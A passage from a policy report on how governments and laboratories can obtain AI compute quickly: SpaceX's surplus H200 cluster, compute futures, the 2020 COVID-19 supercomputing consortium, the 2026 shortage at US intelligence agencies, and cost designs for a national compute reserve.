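Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that Google's contract runs through June 2029. Google waited about four months and Anthropic less than one, although both rented from SpaceX. The lease that Cape Fear Advisors found in TeraWulf's filings is more typical of a large deal. So a late buyer can get a big cluster quickly if the machines are already running and the owner would rather rent them out than use them, but very few clusters meet both conditions at any one time.

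### The H200s that Anthropic gave up

The cluster of H200s that Anthropic decided not to keep has about 50,000 chips. In November, 钛媒体 reported that SpaceX was asking about $5 per chip per hour. At that price, a new tenant would pay about $183 million a month for the whole cluster from early 2027.

This is the same number of accelerators as in the roll-off example, and they all come free at one site on one date. Real contracts often end in large blocks like this, so a buyer may find nothing for a year and then a whole cluster in a week. The laboratory could use this cluster. At rated speed, 50,000 H200s provide about four fifths of the computing power of the 24,000 GB200s it originally ordered. Renting the cluster for a year would cost about $2.2 billion, slightly more than 50 megawatts would cost at CoreWeave's short-contract price.

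Musk disputes that Anthropic is leaving. Reports from a meeting with financial analysts suggested that Anthropic would not rent from SpaceX beyond mid-2027, though 吕 notes that Anthropic had not confirmed them. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the compute back but expected the opposite. He later said that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more compute, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026). Both accounts could be partly right, since Anthropic may want newer chips in place of old H200s.

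SpaceX told US regulators in June that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because compute was so scarce. With this offer, SpaceX is seeking those customers at a discount and several weeks ahead, which suggests that finding new customers for 50,000 older chips takes some effort. A late buyer therefore has more bargaining power than it had in the spring.

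More of this capacity may follow. SpaceX had about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September, and 凤凰网科技's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports that Musk was confident of adding around 10 gigawatts in 2027. That would be nearly two thirds of the IT power at all 99 sites Epoch AI covers, so his forecast deserves some doubt. But according to 吕, the broker Nomura expects SpaceX to take 20% to 40% of the large Nvidia racks shipped next year. If SpaceX builds even half of what Musk predicts, much of the compute available at short notice in 2027 could depend on SpaceX's decisions.

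### What a government could not copy

Anthropic could use Colossus 1 quickly because it already ran its models on Nvidia chips and had engineers who could take over bare machines. It also didn't need a government to approve the building or its staff. A public agency with the same budget might get the machines in a month but still be unable to run its work on them.

Classified work creates the longest delays. In the United States, a company needs a facility clearance before it can do it, and anyone who can access the data needs a personal clearance. A top-secret clearance can take more than six months. An agency could send its own cleared staff to run the machines, but it would need enough people who can operate a very large cluster, and the supplier's repair staff would still need escorts.

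The network is a separate obstacle. Commercial suppliers usually manage their clusters remotely and let several customers share storage and connections. But secret data needs an isolated network with its own storage and management systems, in a building that meets the government's security rules. When the rental ends, the agency may have to keep or destroy every drive that held the data, so cloud companies build secret capacity separately. Amazon said in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on almost 1.3 gigawatts of computing for the US government, including capacity in its secret and top-secret cloud regions. It planned to start construction in 2026.

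The available chips may also not suit the buyer's software. Many government programs for weather, physics or engineering were written for ordinary processors or need high-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's B300 has less than a twentieth of the H100's rated speed for 64-bit calculations, so the returned H200s could be much more useful for high-precision programs than a newer cluster that costs twice as much. A laboratory that has only used Nvidia chips would also need time to move its programs to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, even if those were available.

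Much emergency work would avoid the first two obstacles. An agency that wants to compare published virus genomes or forecast a flood can often use an ordinary commercial cluster if it has already approved the supplier and tested its software there. If it starts those checks after the emergency begins, they could take longer than finding chips.

### Protecting the budget with futures and options

A buyer may know it will need compute next year but be unable to sign a contract for it now. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan proposed financial markets for compute as part of the solution. It noted that large-scale users often had to sign long contracts that universities and start-ups couldn't afford, and that the United States had solved similar problems with "spot and forward markets for commodities". In a spot market people buy for immediate use, and in a forward market they agree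 today on a price for later delivery. Market sources told MeriTalk that no such market for compute existed at the time.

Parts of a derivatives market for compute now exist. Silicon Data and Ornn publish the rental price indexes that derivatives contracts need. Ornn also arranges swaps, in which one party pays the other according to how Ornn's index moves. In January 2026, the exchange operator Architect announced plans to list futures based on Ornn's prices. These products are cash-settled, so the parties exchange money when the contract ends and the buyer receives no machines.

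In an invented example, a laboratory expects to rent 50,000 H200s for three months next summer, or about 110 million GPU-hours. It buys cash-settled futures for that many hours at $5 per GPU-hour. The table shows what happens if the index then rises or falls.

| | Rent rises to $8 | Rent falls to $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for the machines | $880 million | $330 million |
| Futures contract | Receives $330 million | Pays $220 million |
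| Final cost | $550 million | $550 million |

The laboratory pays $550 million either way, so it can set its budget a year ahead. But if rents rise to $8 because every cluster is full, it receives $330 million and still has no accelerators. The money would help it outbid another buyer but wouldn't increase the number of chips available.

An option has an upfront cost but limits the buyer's loss. If the laboratory paid 50 cents an hour for the right to be compensated for any rise in rents above $5, the option would cost $55 million. The laboratory would then pay at most $605 million in total, and only $385 million if rents fell to $3. This suits a government that may never need the compute, because it can lose at most $55 million.

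Both contracts work only if the index follows the price the buyer would actually pay. An index built from on-demand list prices, which suppliers seldom change, might barely move in a sudden shortage, leaving the laboratory with neither chips nor compensation. An index built from small deals could fall while large clusters got more expensive, as Musk says happened in November. The market may also be too small for a big buyer, since somebody has to take the other side of a $550 million position.

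Futures could still increase the supply of short rentals in the long run. A neocloud that sells futures fixes part of its income even without a long-term tenant, so a bank might lend it money for a cluster to rent out by the month. The bank would still worry about empty machines, because futures cover the price but not the number of hours sold. A buyer that needs guaranteed access to machines has to pay a supplier to keep them available.

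## What happened when governments needed compute they had not ordered?

In March 2020 the US government wanted supercomputers for COVID-19 research, and scientists started the first project about two weeks after the organisers began talking. But in 2026 US intelligence agencies needed newer accelerators than they had. The White House approved a $9 billion request for them in May, but the agencies had to use older chips in the meantime.

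### Two weeks to the first project

In early March 2020, many organisations were separately offering computing to COVID-19 researchers. The National Science Foundation opened its supercomputers to them, and Google offered $20 million in cloud credits. On 11 March IBM began to explore a joint effort. That weekend it spoke to the Energy Department's national laboratories, which then ran the world's two fastest supercomputers, and on 17 March it approached the White House. According to *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022), the president announced the consortium on 22 March, the first researchers applied on 24 March and the first project started on 26 March.

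The organisers saved time by doing without contracts. The founding members included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA, the Energy Department and two universities. They agreed to a short statement of intent, under which each would provide computing and staff for free, at its own risk and without holding the others liable. The organisers also adapted a National Science Foundation system, which already handled nearly 2,000 requests for supercomputer time a year, to take the new applications.

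A panel of scientists judged each proposal on its likely benefit to the pandemic response, whether the method would work, and whether it needed a supercomputer. They also considered the team's experience and how much computing it wanted. A second group, representing the members that supplied machines, then matched the successful proposals to particular computers. Finally, researchers needed approval from the computer's host, the only stage that involved signing anything. The organisers had expected this stage to be slow, but it typically took a day or two. By late 2021 they had reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported over 115 projects.

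The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium began with more than 300 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). It had at least 485 by July 2020, when Japan's Fugaku, then the world's fastest supercomputer, joined, according to Nextgov's *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (2020). It eventually had more than 600, contributed by 43 members in several countries.

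These figures cover the machines members owned, but members gave only part of those machines' time to COVID-19 work. Nobody knows the exact share, because the organisers never had time to connect the machines to a common accounting system.

The pool was also small by the standards of 2026. The consortium's website, *The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, lists 49,800 GPUs, about twice as many as the laboratory in the earlier example wanted. But if they were all V100s, the Nvidia chip in the two fastest American machines of the time, their combined speed on AI work was roughly that of 6,000 H100s, about a tenth of what the laboratory's order would provide.

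### What the projects produced and what they delayed

Some projects gave useful results quickly. A team at the University of Tennessee identified three approved drugs that stopped live coronavirus from infecting cells. Engineers at Duke University modelled the air flow through a ventilator shared by patients whose lungs had different resistance, which let them apply to US regulators for emergency authorisation.

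Brase and colleagues nevertheless call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". They helped to run the consortium and had reason to praise it, so the admission is credible. Projects on patient care did worst, although they could have saved lives soonest. Their teams had less experience with supercomputers and weak links to hospitals, and privacy rules limited the patient data they could use.

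The lack of contracts also restricted the consortium to open research that scientists meant to publish, because there was no agreement on who would own the results. A drug company couldn't use it for confidential work on a treatment. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), which used this experience to propose a permanent reserve, adds that the model was inadequate for cybersecurity, disaster recovery and many defence uses.

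The members' supercomputers were also already in use. COVID-19 researchers got the compute for free, but the National Science and Technology Council acknowledges that the pandemic work delayed other science projects and put a heavy load on staff. It doesn't say how many projects were delayed or for how long.

The organisers concluded that owning powerful computers isn't enough to respond to a crisis. They wished they had involved the health and emergency agencies earlier. They also wanted permanent staff to review proposals, and prearranged permission to use the government's own machines.

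### Why the intelligence agencies ran short

The New York Times made the second case public in May 2026, in a report that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB200. The CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies had too few of these chips on their classified networks, which hampered their attempts to test or use the models.

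The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for facilities that could run such chips. AI models needed more computing than many experts had expected even a year or two before. The agencies' existing data centres couldn't easily supply the power and liquid cooling the new racks need.

The agencies couldn't rent somebody else's building, as a commercial buyer could have, because their secret work has to stay on isolated networks in secure buildings. They mostly use Amazon's classified cloud, and Amazon had only just started its $50 billion expansion of government computing. Officials could have moved some problems to unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

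The worldwide chip shortage was only part of the agencies' problem. Even if Nvidia had offered them 50,000 Grace Blackwell chips in May, they would have had few suitable places to put them. Officials expected a significant delay before Amazon and other providers could build the data centres, even if the money came quickly.

At the building cost used earlier, about $44 billion per gigawatt, $9 billion would pay for roughly 200 megawatts and 98,000 GB200s, four times as many as the laboratory ordered. Secure sites cost more than commercial ones, so the agencies would probably get fewer GB200s. They may rent capacity from Amazon instead of buying it.

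The administration also moved $800 million from other programmes to get some capacity sooner. This is called reprogramming, and it is quicker than asking for new money because Congress has already provided the funds. At commercial cost, the $800 million would pay for about 18 megawatts, a little over a third of what the laboratory wanted.

### A model that could run on older chips

While they waited, the agencies could use Anthropic's Mythos, a model released to a small group of users in April 2026. It ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation, which the agencies already had. It was said to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which is a large part of the NSA's work.

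The difficulty was political. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its technology. When Anthropic resisted, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain threat. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using the model anyway.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the two sides were finalising a classified contract in May that left out the phrase "any lawful use" and barred the agency from using the model on Americans' data. The agencies could accept this fairly easily because the law already restricts their spying on Americans. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon didn't cover the NSA, so the agency would have needed a separate deal to use the newest ChatGPT models even if the right chips had arrived.

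This was a sensible stopgap, but the NSA got it partly by luck. One of the best models happened to run on old chips, and its developer was willing to negotiate despite the quarrel. The agency also became more dependent on a single company, at least for a time. And because the model ran less efficiently on older chips, the agency got less work from each chip than commercial customers got from Grace Blackwells.

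### The June memorandum and the search for the money

On 5 June the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a plan for giving all of these agencies "adequate access to advanced computing resources". The plan was to include new high-security computing facilities, but only if Congress funded them. The memorandum also called for a "Strategic Reserve" of AI experts from outside government, not of chips.

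Another part of the memorandum would make emergency rentals harder. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic will let either side leave on 90 days' notice. That term would be hard to reconcile with the rule if an agency ran such a system on SpaceX's machines. A supplier would probably want a longer contract or a higher price in exchange for giving up the right to take its machines back.

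On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in extra spending for the current year, mostly defence-related. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) doesn't mention the $9 billion for chips. But the Pentagon's $67.1 billion share also covers intelligence activities, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* notes, and includes $12.1 billion for "other classified programs". *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that only about $1 billion of this $12.1 billion is for the war with Iran, which leaves about $11 billion, enough to include the chip request.

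There is one other place to look. The Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026), which the Pentagon gave to the Senate on 21 July, includes "advanced computing" in an $11.6 billion group with drones, satellites and cyber defence. Three lines in the original letter add up to almost exactly that amount:

- $2.4 billion for drones
- $4 billion for target tracking and satellite networks
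- $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy"

So the computing money in that group is probably part of the $5.1 billion, which is too small to include the full $9 billion. If the June request includes the chip money at all, most of that money must be in the classified line.

As of early December 2026, neither a decision on the $9 billion nor a delivery date for the chips appears to be public. The agencies may already have their money, because Congress can approve secret spending without publishing what it is for. In July, the House Intelligence Committee approved a bill that gives priority to AI, according to *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (Vance, 2026). That kind of bill sets policy and permits spending, but Congress has to provide the money in a separate law.

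In June, Amazon said it would give US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). Credits make computing cheaper, but they don't help an agency whose classified cloud lacks the right chips. In August, Amazon and Nvidia announced plans for federal "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs (Edwards, 2026, *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*). That is close to what $9 billion would buy at commercial cost, though this may be a coincidence.

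### Annual budgets and multi-year contracts

The agencies' first problem was that nobody had budgeted for the chips, and the US budget process makes that slow to correct. An agency that discovered a need in May 2026 had missed the 2027 request, which had already gone to Congress, and would normally have to wait for the 2028 budget. That money can't arrive before the financial year starts on 1 October 2027. On the timelines worked out earlier, the agency would have working chips in December 2028 if it had a finished building, or September 2030 if it had to build one. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so newer chips would probably come out during the wait.

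Congress often finishes late as well. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), the defence spending bill for the 2027 financial year, was still a committee draft on 15 November, six weeks into the year it would fund. When a spending bill is late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding at the old rate. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-37* (2025) did this for existing projects in the 2026 financial year, but it became law only on 12 November 2025, ending a government shutdown that had begun with the financial year on 1 October. An agency can use a continuing resolution to keep old data centres running, but normally not to start a large new project.

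One-off funding avoids the wait for the regular budget cycle but is less dependable. In its 2027 budget, the Pentagon asked for $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", computing the government would own outright. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found that the whole amount depended on a separate reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that leading Republicans on the spending committees had said another such bill was not an option.

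Another weakness, according to Lackey, is that the military pays for most AI software from its operations accounts, which also fund training and maintenance and which the Iran war had drained. Rented compute may well have to compete for the same money, because it is also a recurring service. Lackey acknowledges that his company sells planning software to the military and would gain from a dedicated fund.

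The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* is just as critical of one-off money. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of its share of the funds. The administration had also asked for $43.4 billion in one-off funds to begin multi-year munitions contracts, which the committee called "at best, a contradiction in terms". According to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, the bill moves nearly $69 billion of such requests into the annual budget, benefiting programmes that include munitions, missile defence and fighter jets.

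Compute suppliers want customers to commit to paying for several years, which annual budgets rarely allow. Suppose an agency wants to rent 50 megawatts. At the 2026 prices given earlier, it would pay about $920 million a year on a five-year contract, or about $2 billion a year on contracts of a few months. The five-year contract would commit the agency to $4.6 billion when Congress has provided money only for the first year. US law generally forbids officials to promise money that Congress hasn't provided.

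The agency could ask Congress for all $4.6 billion at once, but it would then have to fit five years of rent into one year's budget. It could sign for one year with a right to renew, but the supplier couldn't borrow against that contract to buy new machines as it could against a take-or-pay commitment. Congress can also give special permission for a multi-year contract, as it has for some munitions, though the agency would usually owe a fee if it cancelled early. If the agency does none of these and keeps paying the short-term price, five years of rent will cost about $10 billion, though a supplier that trusted the government to renew might charge less.

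Annual budgets do let elected representatives stop a programme that isn't working, and the Senate committee warns that multi-year contracts commit a growing share of the budget and leave less for unforeseen needs. The objection to multi-year contracts is especially strong for chips, which go out of date quickly. An agency that signed a rigid five-year contract in 2021 might have spent 2026 paying for chips that couldn't run the newest models. The committee also says multi-year contracts suit products with a settled design, and a contract for whatever accelerator is best in 2029 doesn't meet that condition.

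### Why compute was easier to find in 2020

The table sets out the main differences between the two cases.

| | COVID-19 consortium, 2020 | Intelligence agencies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | 15 days after IBM began to explore the idea | No public delivery date more than six months after the request became known |
| Machines needed | Many kinds of existing supercomputer and cloud server | Grace Blackwell racks at secure sites |
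| Type of work | Open research | Secret intelligence work |
| Payment | Members donated computing and staff time | $9 billion requested and $800 million moved |
| Agreements | A simple statement of intent | A negotiated contract with each company |

The organisers in 2020 could use machines that were already running, many of which the government owned or funded. They didn't need to outbid anyone, because the laboratories could delay other research. In 2026, much of the best AI hardware belongs to companies whose customers pay for every hour of it, so lending it to a government would cost them a lot of revenue.

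High prices also limit how much compute a donation can buy. Google gave $20 million in credits in 2020. At the short-contract price, the same amount in 2026 would pay for the laboratory's 24,000 chips for less than four days. The $1 billion that Amazon offered the intelligence agencies would last about six months.

Companies had good reasons to be generous in 2020. The pandemic threatened everyone, and the work was public and uncontroversial. Intelligence work brings no such publicity, and AI companies limit how governments may use their models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a disagreement over such limits can threaten an agency's access to a model that already runs on its machines.

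The consortium's work was also easy to divide because it was made up of more than 100 separate projects. The organisers could send one to IBM and another to a university, and a slow machine held up only the project using it. The agencies, by contrast, needed a particular kind of rack, because the newest ChatGPT models wouldn't run on their older chips, no matter how many of those they added.

Secrecy probably made the biggest difference. A COVID-19 researcher could start on almost any consortium member's computer within a day or two of being matched to it. The intelligence agencies could have made little use of even a donated cluster unless it met their security rules. The consortium had a milder version of this problem, because restrictions on patient data and company secrets limited some of its most urgent work. A health ministry with confidential records could be in a position closer to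 the intelligence agencies' than to that of the scientists in 2020.

The government could probably repeat the 2020 approach for open research today, because the Energy Department still runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and can decide whose work goes first. That would help scientists simulate a new virus, but it would be much less useful to a team that had to run the newest commercial AI model on secret data.

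## What would it take to hold compute in reserve for an emergency?

A compute reserve is capacity that a government owns or has under contract and can use at once in an emergency. At late-2026 rents, keeping 50,000 idle H200s ready all year would cost $2.2–2.9 billion. A government could cut that by more than two thirds if it lent the machines to other users until it needed them. It would also need legal powers, trained staff and software that runs on the chips. When US officials rehearsed using a reserve in 2024, they expected the legal powers to cause more delay than the technology.

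### The 2021 blueprint

In October 2021 the National Science and Technology Council proposed a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would turn the improvised methods of the COVID-19 consortium into a permanent system. Government laboratories, universities, companies and non-profits would agree in advance to supply computers, software, data or experts in a crisis, and would otherwise carry on with their normal work. The model was the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of airline aircraft that the US military can call on in an emergency.

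A permanent programme office would recruit the members, negotiate the agreements and match users to machines. A separate federal body would approve activation, so the people running the reserve could not declare an emergency themselves. Members would hold at least one exercise a year with the epidemiologists, hurricane modellers or crisis managers who might need the machines.

The office would cost about $2 million a year, and a software platform to connect the members' machines another $2 million. The main expense is extra computing capacity, which the council estimated at 20% of what an agency already spends on computing. If an agency planned to buy a $500 million supercomputer, for example, the reserve would pay another $100 million to make it 20% larger. The agency would use the whole machine in normal times and promise to hand over half of it in an emergency. The reserve would then get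 60% of the capacity the agency first planned to buy, for 20% of the price, but only because the agency would stop much of its own work.

The plan doesn't fully provide for secret or commercial work. The council wrote that a reserve should support defence, cybersecurity and private drug research, but it also expected users to publish their results and release their data and code. Defence ministries and drug companies often couldn't do that.

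Almost three years later the reserve had a pilot office but was not operating. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes a rehearsal held that August. Twenty experts, mostly from government agencies, discussed how they would respond to a spill of liquid natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. They thought agencies could solve the technical problems of working together fairly quickly, but that getting the authority to share machines or data could take months even in a crisis, and might need a new law or a presidential order.

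No company took part in the exercise because the organisers had chosen to start with government agencies, so it couldn't test whether companies, which own most AI hardware, would release it.

### OpenAI's call for "strategic compute"

On 26 May 2026, four days after The New York Times reported the intelligence agencies' chip shortage, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress, urging them to secure "strategic compute" (Lehane, 2026). He meant a ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and operators for running the most advanced models, and said it should be "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". He argued that models improve within months while new compute takes much longer to install, so an agency that waits for a new model before ordering hardware will always be behind.

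The argument about timing is sound, and the intelligence agencies' experience supports it. But OpenAI sells models to the government and would gain from the policy, because newer chips would let the agencies run OpenAI's latest models instead of relying on Anthropic's Mythos.

Lehane didn't say how large the reserve should be, what it would cost or what rules would govern its use. He also didn't clearly separate the permanent capacity an agency needs to run AI models every day from the extra capacity it needs for a few weeks in a sudden crisis. His main example concerns daily use. Los Alamos National Laboratory could run OpenAI's o3 model securely because it already had a suitable supercomputer, Venado. But Venado was a working research machine, so the example supports buying modern computers for daily use more than it supports holding some in reserve. Having the hardware ready also didn't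 guarantee having the newest model, since Los Alamos announced its launch of o3 on 28 August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-5.

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes a more specific proposal for permanent capacity. It calls for secure data centres with the computing power of at least 100,000 H100s, built or converted in perhaps 18 months and shared by the military and intelligence agencies. That much computing would cost about $3.6 billion at commercial prices. The timetable is plausible only for a site that already has electrical power.

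The brief also illustrates how little compute the military had. In 2025, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 H100s for classified work. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing on classified networks.

### Does the comparison with oil hold?

Lehane compared strategic compute with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but acknowledged that the two differ. The United States created the petroleum reserve in 1975, after an Arab oil embargo, and stores crude oil in underground salt caverns. Oil pumped into a cavern in 1985 is still useful today, and the government can sell any oil it no longer needs.

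Accelerators age much faster. A shortage can raise the rental price of old chips, as it did in 2026, but the intelligence agencies found that these chips may not be able to run a new model.

Holding accelerators in reserve also wastes more than holding oil, because an accelerator that sits idle for a year loses that year's work for good, while oil left in the ground can still be burned later. Leaving 50,000 accelerators idle for a year would lose 438 million chip-hours. But using accelerators in an emergency doesn't consume them as it does oil, so the same machines can be used again a month later.

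The comparison with stored oil works best if the supply of new chips stops. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips and depends on machines that only one Dutch company produces. If a war closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan, existing accelerators would become more valuable, as stored oil does in an embargo. A government might then need its reserve for years, so it should plan which essential work would keep access to the accelerators.

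Critics also worry that a reserve would take chips from companies that need them now. The think tank CNAS (2026) expected chip production to limit the growth of AI computing for at least a year, so a government buyer would compete for scarce output. A reserve of 50,000 H200s would equal about 0.3% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025, too little to change chip prices much, but a reserve of a million could have a much larger effect.

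### How large should a reserve be?

The best public clue to how much compute a reserve would need comes from the US war with Iran in 2026. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that favours a reserve, says the military's daily use of AI rose about 45-fold during the campaign. It peaked at 20 billion tokens a day, an average of about 231,000 a second. If each accelerator handled only 100 tokens a second, about 2,300 accelerators could have met that demand. SCSP expects a war with China to need far more compute than the Pentagon currently plans for.

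Updating a model for new battlefield conditions may take more hardware than running it. Carroll (2026) writes in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* that updating often takes thousands of GPUs. These figures suggest that a reserve of 5,000 to 10,000 accelerators could be useful, at a tenth to a fifth of the costs below. A government should base the size of its reserve on the jobs it expects to run, because a team that has tested its software on 4,000 chips may not know how to use 50,000.

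### What three designs would cost

A government can keep its machines idle, lend them out until it needs them, or pay for the right to displace someone else's work. A reserve of 50,000 H200s would be about the size of the cluster SpaceX was offering for early 2027. Renting it for a year means paying for 50,000 × 8,760 hours, or 438 million chip-hours, which costs $2.2–2.9 billion at $5 to $6.53 an hour, even if the chips sit idle.

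Now suppose the government rents the machines out as preemptible capacity, at 70% of the market rate, and takes them back in an emergency. As long as it pays the market rate itself,

net cost = chip-hours × market rate × (1 − 0.7 × share of hours let)

The net cost falls to $0.7–0.9 billion if customers rent every hour, and is $1.0–1.3 billion if they rent 80%. A three-month emergency would add about $0.4 billion in lost income at the lower rent.

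The government also takes the risk that rents fall. If it signed at $5 and the market rate then dropped to $3, it would collect only $2.10 an hour and lose about $1.3 billion a year. The 70% guess may be too low in normal times, though. Amazon can take back a preemptible machine on any day, whereas a reserve might do so once in several years, so customers should pay more for the reserve's machines.

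An owned reserve would cost the government less than a rented one, even if the owned reserve sat idle and the government lent out the rented one. About 19,800 GB200s have the same total rated speed as 50,000 H200s. At the costs given earlier, a site for them would cost $1.8 billion to build and equip. Spread over the life of the equipment, and with running costs included, that comes to about $0.35 billion a year, or $0.54 billion if the government replaces the computing equipment every three years. Renting costs more because rents in late 2026 included the supplier's profit and a large premium for scarcity. But the government would wait about three years for a new site, and a secure one would cost more.

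An owned reserve that rents out its machines might pay for itself. If it charged 70% of the market rate and rented out every hour, it would break even at a market rate of about $2.90 an hour for a GB200, or $4.40 if the machines were replaced every three years. Recent five-year contracts were close to the higher figure. In a slump, income would fall well short of costs, and private suppliers would probably object to a subsidised competitor whatever the state of the market.

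Standby contracts are hardest to price because no market for them exists. Judging by Colossus 1, 50,000 H200s use about 68 megawatts. A developer earning as much per megawatt as Anthropic did at its best would lose about $850 million if it gave up those chips for three months. The US government had activated the Civil Reserve Air Fleet three times in about 70 years, according to Federal Times' *US has planes, boats on call for emergencies. Why not satellites?* (2023). Compensation would average $36 million a year if the government used a compute reserve as rarely, or $170 million if it used the reserve every five years. The developer would also want a yearly fee.

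| Design | Yearly cost for the equivalent of 50,000 H200s | Earliest use | Who gives way in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented and idle | $2.2–2.9 billion | Early 2027 | Nobody |
| Rented and lent out | $0.7–0.9 billion if fully let | Early 2027 | Customers who accepted the risk for a discount |
| Owned and idle | $0.35–0.54 billion | About three years | Nobody |
| Owned and lent out | Near zero at high rents, up to $0.54 billion with no customers | About three years | Customers who accepted the risk for a discount |
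| Standby contract | A fee, plus about $850 million for each three-month use | After signing and testing | The supplier's ordinary customers |

Keeping machines idle makes sense mainly for work that must begin within minutes or can't share hardware with anyone. For most other emergencies, lending the machines out is better value. But the government has to be willing to take them back, which gets harder if the borrowers include hospitals or other government departments that have come to depend on the cheap compute. It should lend mainly to users who can stop without much harm, such as research teams that save their work regularly.

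### What the air fleet suggests about standby contracts

Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* explains that airlines commit selected aircraft by contract for emergencies in which the military doesn't have enough of its own. The Wikipedia article of the same name says the airlines must have aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage of activation.

Airlines join the Civil Reserve Air Fleet largely because membership brings ordinary government business. The U.S. Code generally reserves the military's domestic airlift contracts for carriers that have aircraft in the fleet or offer to put some in. A compute version could require any company selling cloud services to the federal government to pledge a small share of its accelerators. If the five companies that own about two thirds of the world's AI compute had each pledged 0.5% of theirs at the end of 2025,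 the government would have had a claim on roughly 53,000 H100-equivalents, though these would have been scattered across different sites.

The incentive can weaken. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CRAFting a New Structure* reported that the Air Force had far less money to reward its carriers as freight to Afghanistan declined. For compute, the available money is currently growing. SCSP puts the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI infrastructure at nearly $30 billion, and even a hyperscaler would want a share of that. But a company that earns almost all its money from AI developers might still decide that government work wasn't worth the obligation.

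Suppliers will also want compensation for losing control. One satellite executive told Federal Times that if the government can make business decisions for a company, "they have to make it worth your while". He also said that satellite networks can shift capacity between customers far more easily than airlines can move aircraft. Accelerators fall between the two, because an operator can stop a job in seconds, but clearing a cluster, testing it and connecting a new user may take days or weeks unless everyone has practised.

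A standby contract therefore has to bind the customers using the machines as well as the company that owns them. If SpaceX promises the government a cluster that it has already rented to Anthropic, it can't keep both promises. Each new customer's contract has to include a right to interrupt their use, probably in return for lower rent, so a government would build up such a reserve gradually as old contracts expire.

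### Security and location

Classified work is the hardest to run on a shared reserve. Carroll, a US Space Force major and a fellow at Georgetown University, opposes filling classified data centres with chips that may sit idle. She would let the military run classified work on commercial GPUs in defined emergencies, with software controlling who can see the data and removing it afterwards. Google's cloud already protects some sensitive but unclassified government data this way. She thinks faster access could let the military retrain an important model in days instead of weeks.

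Current rules don't allow this for classified work, and Carroll acknowledges that software controls can fail. Commercial sites may employ foreign nationals and have weaker physical security. An attacker who had rented a machine earlier might also have tampered with its low-level software. Her approach seems reasonable for information that will be outdated in a few days, but much less so for the names of secret agents.

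SCSP's proposal reduces the risk by having officials secure and certify commercial data centres in peacetime, so that they can switch to classified work in a war. CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos already have plans for a classified AI cloud, announced in July 2026, and The Next Web (2026) reports that Leidos will handle the accreditation and secure design. Certifying a few buildings would take time and money, but officials could do it before the emergency.

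A reserve also has to survive the emergency it is meant for. Ma (2026) reports in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* that Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Middle East at the start of the 2026 war. In 2021, Hewlett Packard Enterprise had warned the organisers of the US reserve that a crisis might knock out some of the computers meant to respond to it. Two sites in different regions would be safer than one, and a government that mostly expects to run trained models would lose little by splitting the machines between them.

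### New chips, staff and drills

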